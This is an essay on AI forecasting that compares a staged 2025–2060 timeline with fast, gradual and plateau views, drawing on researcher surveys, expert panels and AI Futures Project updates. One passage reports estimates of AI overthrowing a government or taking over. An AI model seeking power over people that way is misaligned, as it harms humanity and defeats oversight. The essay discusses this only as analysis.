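# AI decade by decade from 2025 to beyond 2060: a staged forecast, its rivals and what would prove it wrong

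## What the staged forecast says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict when machines will gain new abilities and when their use will spread. Some forecasters give a single year, and others give a range or a probability for each year. A staged forecast divides the coming decades into periods and assigns each a typical level of ability and use.

The staged forecast runs from 2025 to beyond 2060. Until 2030, AI systems built for single tasks keep improving. During the 2030s, systems that can do many kinds of task spread through industry. Towards 2060 and after, either prototypes of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appear or progress levels off. AGI here means roughly a machine that can do nearly all the desk work of skilled professionals. The forecast is a composite, not the work of any one person or institution, and is useful because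 it makes definite predictions decade by decade.

### The four periods

The forecast for each period combines a claim about capability (what the best systems can do) with a claim about industry (what firms and public services do with them). Either claim can be wrong even if the other is right. Each period's forecast also depends on an assumption that some forecasters reject.

| Period | Capability | Industry | Assumption |
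|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | Narrow systems get better at their own tasks | Firms add AI to separate tasks, and staff check the results | Rising test scores do not turn into dependable work within five years |
| 2030 to 2040 | General-purpose systems become reliable enough for everyday work in most fields | General-purpose systems spread, and by 2040 most industries use them routinely | Chips, electricity and money for AI keep growing after 2030, and firms reorganise within about a decade |
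| 2040 to 2060 | AGI prototypes appear towards the end of the period, or the best systems stop improving much | Use deepens where AI is already established and reaches slower sectors | AI speeds up AI research only modestly, so the remaining gap takes decades to close |
| After 2060 | AGI matures, or the plateau continues | AGI moves from prototype to ordinary use, or industry goes on refining older systems | Even a working prototype needs years to change an economy |

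The schedule's only real commitment on AGI is that nobody will build it before about 2040. If AGI existed in 2032, the whole timetable after 2030 would be wrong. From 2040 onwards the schedule is hard to prove wrong, because it allows for both AGI and a plateau, and almost any slow outcome fits.

### The terms

A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or a small family of tasks. A program that marks possible tumours on mammograms is narrow because it cannot write the letter to the patient. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples. Either model can summarise a contract and then write computer code. The border between narrow and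 general is blurred. The report also counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that kind to several related problems, but another author could reasonably call it narrow.

AGI has no agreed definition. Here it means AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost, unless a source uses the term differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a regular survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, gives specific thresholds. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. One product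 would therefore have to beat nine in ten tax accountants at nine-tenths of their desk work, and do the same for translators, actuaries and everyone else who works mainly with information. If the accountant costs $60 an hour, the machine could cost up to $300. The policy research organisation RAND (2025), in a study with the Centre for Future Generations, uses a less demanding definition, systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which AI could meet years before it met the Institute's.

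Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about something more demanding than either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, such as wiring a new house. The definition excludes only aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, also gives an older definition under which HLMI need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so it matters which definition a forecaster uses.

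Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Before asking about it, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when four jobs would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. The survey's definitions of full automation and HLMI both tell respondents to think of feasibility and ignore adoption. If machines could outperform every surgeon but the law reserved surgery for people, surgery would still count as automatable. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues give as one possible reason why researchers dated full automation almost seventy years later than HLMI, although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing.

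A plateau is a period of years in which the best systems gain little new ability, even if their use still spreads. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, while the number of passengers has multiplied. AI would be on a plateau if the best model of 2045 could do barely more than the best model of 2040, while hospitals and tax offices were still installing both. Sarma and colleagues list several possible triggers for a long stagnation, including technical limits, shortages of computing power, tighter credit and public backlash.

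### The first stage, restated

Read literally, the first stage of the schedule has already failed, because the AI in wide use in 2026 is not "narrow". Bengio and colleagues wrote at the start of the year that at least 700 million people were using leading general-purpose systems each week.

A fairer version of the forecast keeps the part that is still unsettled, which is that AI won't do dependable unsupervised work across most occupations before 2030. A system can be general and still fall short of this. It may do a task well one day and badly the next, do it well only when someone is watching, or work dependably on its own only in programming and a few other occupations.

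Even the restated stage is in doubt. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and gathered more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how AI models handled them. On tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030.

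Those figures cover only text-based tasks and count work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient. Errors also compound. If a job consists of ten tasks in a row that succeed or fail independently, a system with an 88% success rate per task gets all ten right about 28% of the time, and one with a 97% rate does so about 74% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than this, but one that builds each step on an undetected error could cause much more damage than a single failed task. Bengio and colleagues judged that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

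### From a working system to a changed economy

Suppose an AI researcher forecasts AGI by 2030, and an economist forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045. Sarma and colleagues use this pair to show how two apparently opposed forecasts can both be right. They separate three steps:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
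- Deployment: the ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows.
- Societal transformation: AI begins to have a measurable effect, on a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

The two forecasts are compatible because the researcher dated the arrival of AGI, while the economist dated the transformation that follows. For example, a laboratory could have AGI in 2030, but legal limits or commercial strategy could keep it off the market until 2032. Firms that then bought it would still have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes, connect it to their records and redesign jobs around it. Enough of them could finish by 2045 for the change to appear in national employment figures.

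Fifteen years between the two would be quick by one historical standard. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to the economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite. They add that the comparison has limits, because software arrives over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help firms to install it. Anyone who expects AI to help greatly with its own installation will put the labour effect well before 2045. If the economist says 2045 because AGI will not exist before 2040, no framework removes the disagreement, and one of the two is wrong. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

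Integration means the use of AI in the ordinary operations of firms and public services, not just its existence in a laboratory or a product. User counts are a poor guide to integration. A clerk at an insurance company who asks a chatbot to polish an email has adopted AI, but the company has integrated it only when it routinely uses AI to process claims.

### How to read a dated forecast

A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The event isn't necessarily more likely in that year than in others. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so half of the probability is spread over the 26 years between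 those last two dates.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel does eventually agree. There is an 80% chance that it ever agrees and, if it does, a 50% chance that it agrees by 2050, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057 or 2058, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough, because each figure is a separate median across many people. The HLMI question is also conditional, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out, for example, a war that stops research.

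The Institute asked forecasters about the panel's future agreement, which is easier to determine than whether AGI exists but is a different event. An earlier report from the same panel missed this kind of distinction and presented one result as a plain probability, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. The corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say, by 2030, that AI most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress, which is a forecast of a share of votes rather than a 23% chance of rapid progress.

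RAND gives 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier", as a plausible window for AGI but attaches no probability to it, so a reader cannot tell whether it covers half of the likely outcomes or nearly all of them. The panel's range of 2039 to 2065 has exactly a 50% chance of including AGI's arrival, given that AGI comes this century. The two ranges barely overlap, probably partly because RAND's definition of AGI is easier to meet.

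A survey average can hide disagreement among experts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses researchers' answers on when it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which shows how unsure a typical respondent was. The middle half of experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048, which shows how much they disagreed with each other. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

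The dates in a scenario can differ from its authors' median forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story depicts something like their mode, the single most likely course of events. When it was published in 2025, the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Where the four views stand

The main views differ on how soon AGI-level capability will arrive and how fast industry will integrate the AI it has. Holders of the fast view expect AGI before 2035 and quick adoption after it. This view has been gaining supporters. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round of updates in November 2026 in which prominent forecasters moved their dates closer, though it also reports many sceptics. Holders of the slow-adoption view think capable AI will take decades to spread. They disagree about when it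 will arrive, but their view is most distinctive if it arrives early.

The gradual view, which puts human-level AI around 2050, is the closest to the staged forecast. Both place AGI late, with general-purpose systems in use across industry well before it. Adoption that wide within about ten years is fast compared with the electrification of factories. On the plateau view, present methods stop short of AGI. That is mainly a claim about capability, and people who hold it can disagree about integration. It fits best with slow integration, because firms have less reason to rebuild their operations around systems that never become dependable.

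| | Integration fast | Integration slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability early** | Fast view: AGI before 2035, with rapid adoption | Slow-adoption view: capable AI soon, decades to spread |
| **Capability late** | Gradual view, and the staged forecast: wide use by 2040, AGI around 2050 or later | Plateau view: present methods stop short of AGI, and use spreads within their limits |

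## The gradual view: human-level AI around 2050

The main evidence for the schedule's later dates is expert opinion. For more than a decade, researchers have asked AI specialists, and more recently people with proven forecasting skill, when machines will match humans. The combined forecasts have mostly reached a 50% chance between 2040 and the early 2060s.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of the earlier survey results. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075, under the older, easier definition mentioned earlier. A short version of the paper came out in 2014, so the mid-century forecast predates ChatGPT by eight years.

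### Four rounds of asking AI researchers

The longest series of surveys began in 2016, and Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led all four rounds. Each time, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues and kept the questions almost identical so that answers could be compared across rounds.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

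| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first two rows are out of date, but the 2016 answers help explain where a schedule like this one comes from. Respondents dated individual tasks and jobs as well as HLMI, so the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, already contained a forecast by decade. They expected AI to overtake people at translating languages in 2024, writing high-school essays in 2026 and driving trucks in 2027. Retail work would follow in 2031, writing a bestseller in 2049, surgery in 2053 and every remaining task by 2061. The staged forecast follows much the same order, from separate skills to whole lines of work to human-level ability at about 2060. The resemblance is partly a weakness, because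 the schedule's AGI date fits what researchers believed in 2016 and 2022 better than what they said in 2023.

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

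The fourth round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents answered in December 2024, and some of their answers were already out of date when the results came out in September 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in the month the results came out, though formal validation could take several years.

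### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is newer and draws on a wider group. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used the demanding definition of AGI described earlier, a commercial product that beats nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation. It measures AI against how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as AI helps them improve.

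The earlier calculation for 2050 also works for the other two dates. It multiplied the median expert's conditional chance by the 80% chance of AGI this century.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

These figures make the schedule look reasonable but far from certain. Its only firm claim about AGI is that nobody will build it before about 2040, and even the forecasts from the panel closest to that timing imply about a 20% chance that this is wrong. They give a 40% chance of AGI between 2039 and 2065, when the schedule expects prototypes, a 20% chance later in the century, and a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. The plateau in the schedule therefore remains quite possible.

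The overall chances are approximate because they come from multiplying two medians, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members. Anna gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 70% chance of arriving by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 20%, and Carla gives 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances are about 67%, 16% and 15%, so the true median is 16%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those surest of AGI also expecting it soonest. Real panelists probably lean that way, since someone who thinks AGI is close has little reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2100, but the 40% is still not precise.

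The panelists were also forecasting when they would agree that AGI exists, which will probably be later than when it is first built. A laboratory could have a qualifying system before it sells one, and checking "every occupation" takes time. A panelist who expects AGI in 2047, followed by three years of debate, would answer 2050. Agreement could also come early, if an impressive product persuades people before anyone has tested it across all occupations.

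Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, within three years of the specialists. This is one of the better points in favour of the gradual view, because superforecasters are chosen for their record of prediction, not their profession. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field. However, the superforecasters may have started from the specialists' published dates.

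In the same wave, respondents forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Superforecasters put that chance at about 66%, and the general public expected less change.

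These answers were higher than in the panel's first wave in the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who rated electricity's level most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from the credit card's level to electricity's. But 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% moved down by more than one.

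The impact forecast supports the schedule's second stage more strongly than the AGI dates support its third. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least as large as agriculture's, but the median figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but many panelists seem to expect AI that falls short of AGI to transform society, which is close to what the schedule predicts for the 2030s.

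### Why the dates fall so late

Part of the reason is the panel's definition, under which AGI arrives only when AI has overtaken people in every desk occupation. It could overtake them in the average one many years earlier. If AI had overtaken programmers, translators and tax accountants by 2032 but not air traffic controllers or hostage negotiators, the definition would still not be met.

The panel's other forecasts suggest that many members have this kind of long tail in mind. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. But both groups put AGI about two decades after that. They accept that AI is progressing rapidly in programming. If anything, they underestimated its progress, since the testing organisation METR had measured three hours by May 2026, close to what they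 expected for December. They disagree with the fast view about how much remains to be done once AI can manage a day's programming.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has explained some of those forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often forecast something halfway between. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Both assumptions concerned test scores and revenue more than AGI, and both turned out too cautious. But they are natural assumptions for anyone who dates AGI to mid-century, because a forecaster who expects the present pace to be temporary, and originality to be a separate and harder problem, will put AGI decades later than the current trend implies.

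AI researchers' beliefs about the causes of progress also give some support to the gradual view. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of one input, such as funding, training data or the fall in the cost of computation. Respondents thought that cheaper computation had mattered most, and researcher effort and better algorithms least, but that every input had contributed substantially. If that is right, a shortage of any one input could slow the field, and a shortage of at least one is likely over twenty-five years. However, most of the same researchers said that progress in their own area had sped up while they had worked in it.

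For a while, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, seemed to confirm the surveys' date by a different method. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. The lower estimates started from the calculation one brain performs while growing up, and the highest from all the calculation nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make such a training run affordable, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, so the forecast no longer gives the surveys much support.

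### How much weight the dates can bear

The most awkward result for anyone who relies on these surveys is the 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour, two events that should nearly coincide. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so one unusual sample can't explain the result.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities besides respondents confusing feasibility with adoption. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so some respondents to the other question may have allowed for wars or bans. Those respondents had also just estimated when four specific jobs would be automated and tried to name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. The word "occupations" may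 also have brought to mind physical work that "tasks" did not.

The occupations that respondents named give some reason to doubt that 2116 is the more considered answer, even if the exercise with real jobs is what pushed the date back. The most common category for the last jobs to be automated was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers evidently think that work like their own is exceptionally hard to automate, but AI has so far advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

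The two questions are very similar, but the schedule depends heavily on which one is used. HLMI by 2047 would fall comfortably inside the schedule's third period, while full automation in 2116 would come half a century after the start of its last. The AI Impacts reanalysis described earlier pooled the two questions and found a median probability of only 20% by 2048. The familiar 2047 date comes from the question that drew the more optimistic answers, so press reports that quote it alone make researchers sound more confident than they were.

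Even within the HLMI question, the date depends on the answer format. The two formats described earlier gave 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year gap between the dates is nearly as long as the schedule's third period, from 2040 to 2060.

The jump between 2022 and 2023 is also odd because the forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while forecasts for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI date on when they expected AI to master particular skills, the two should have shifted by more similar amounts. More likely, many of them have a general sense of how fast the field is moving and turn it into a year when asked. That sense contains real information about the state of the research, but it gives little reason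 to prefer 2050 to 2040 or 2060.

It may also explain why the date stays near mid-century even when the question changes so much. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions at the level of a typical person, and the 2026 panel considered every desk occupation at the level of the top tenth. HLMI adds physical work to that. Anyone with a detailed timetable in mind should give these three events clearly different dates, but the answers are all within about ten years of each other. Part of the agreement may be coincidence, since the groups and the survey years differ.

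Critics more often object to the sample. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts approached in 2023 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many seemed to assume that AI threatens human existence. If sceptics tend to refuse, the survey will overstate what the field believes.

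AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses non-response bias at length. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid respondents and sent many reminders, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Another group's comparable survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts accepts that some people don't respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this could explain 10% of non-respondents, but AI Impacts thinks the true share is probably lower and that even 10% would matter little. It seems too relaxed about the effect of 10%, which would be about 1,700 people, against 2,778 who answered. If most of them expected HLMI very late, their absence would have made the forecast date earlier.

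Much of the FAQ is a defence of the survey's results on extinction, where the worry about bias is greatest, so it has less bearing on dates. The clearest measured bias in the dates makes the forecast too late rather than too early. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this alone would give a year slightly earlier than 2047. Most other groups responded at similar rates, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues.

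AI Impacts calls the dates "rough estimates". It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments and firms already act on guesses about AI, usually unstated ones, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

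## The fast view: AGI before 2035

People who hold the fast view expect AGI before 2035, and some expect it in 2027 or 2028. They agree with the staged forecast that AI will advance from separate skills to everything a professional can do at a desk. But they think AI will soon do most of the research behind further advances, so changes that the staged forecast spreads over thirty years would take only a few years.

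### The argument step by step

*Will we have AGI by 2030?* is one of the fullest statements of the case. Todd, the panel member whose forecasts of test scores proved too cautious, wrote it for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

The argument starts from how quickly AI is taking on longer tasks. In programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, the length of task that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, which is eightfold growth per year. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, nearly six doublings beyond the three hours that METR measured in May 2026. AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in spring 2028 at the recent pace and in autumn 2029 at the older one.

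Programming comes early because a computer can check the results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The correct solutions then become training material for the next model. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, AI scores were already too high for the test to measure further progress.

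People who hold the fast view expect AI to take over AI research next, because that work has much in common with programming and mathematics. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses two milestones for this stage. The first is an automated coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which must also choose which experiments are worth running. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

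AI would then help with AI research, which would shorten the remaining steps. Todd thinks this feedback could fit three to five years of progress into less than one year, which might take AI from just short of AGI to far beyond it in a few months.

The project's next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the step sceptics most often dispute. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the project treats this step as more AI research, while people who expect AGI late think other things will hold it up, such as collecting data in other fields. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might invent a better way to train AI to manage hospitals, but it could still have to wait months to find out whether patients did better.

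Investment in compute and the number of researchers can't keep growing at today's rates much beyond 2030, so Todd expects that by about then either AI will be driving its own progress or progress will slow. Todd thinks the heads of the AI companies are too optimistic, but still puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast

The dates in the best-known fast forecast moved much earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The expert panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, even though the panel's standard for AGI is less demanding.

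A study by METR influenced them most. They infer from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
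| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much extra speed each gain in general ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of research feedback by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one date will be too early. The date from Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress, which is a large part of what sceptics deny.

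The February date is the weakest. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, so the date comes from a small set of unusually fast runs. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. The forecasters say that the model went wrong but have not settled where. Because the result was so unlikely under the model, the measurement may also be wrong.

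All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI Futures Project members were inconsistent about this until August 2026, when they agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This assumption makes their dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would. If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2028 on this condition, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their unconditional forecast is 35%. The group's members are calling for a pause, and if they got one, we would learn little from a quiet 2027 about whether their forecasts had been right.

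### How the dates moved

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three co-authors in April 2025, is a scenario with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within 2027. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when this would happen moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another co-author, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events go at least that quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that measured progress has since run at roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the story's pace.

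The two authors' median dates went later and then earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Burst of progress (Kokotajlo); a slightly stronger automated coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
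| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The later dates at the start of 2026 followed a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before then. By November 2026 the group believed that AI was already helping far more than they had expected, so the main reason for the later dates no longer held.

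In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks with 80% success to completing one-year tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, this change makes the date about six months earlier.

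In August the group added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates the uplift method with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

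This calculation depends only weakly on how much AI helps today. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the predicted date would move back about a year, to May 2029. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would move to early 2030. The target may be the least certain part, because a large speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that AI could manage without them. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the August update.

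Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for each, and the group accepts that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

The ranges around the medians are also wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070, which is later than the start of the schedule's final stage. Three months later Lifland thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence can justify a change this big, but the forecast could move back just as quickly.

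### Other forecasters and their definitions

The heads of AI laboratories can see unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors believe AGI is close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. A year later he said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

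Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, whereas in January 2025 he said three to five. Both forecasts point to roughly 2028 to 2030, so most of the apparent change is due to time passing.

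Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, has long given about a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By this he means AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is much easier than beating top experts. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said that AGI was already here, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

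Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking personally, and by superintelligence he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's separate estimate that AI will take over, which is lower partly because AI that could seize power might not try.

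Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, despite having spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness. Patel still defends that point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an even earlier date. If the current acceleration compounds, which is a big assumption, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional calculation, not a median estimate like the 2040 date Cotra gave in 2022.

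Some people who take the fast view seriously put its odds lower. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an explosion of progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Even this relatively sceptical forecast conflicts with a schedule in which AGI prototypes appear towards 2060.

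### A slower version from Epoch AI

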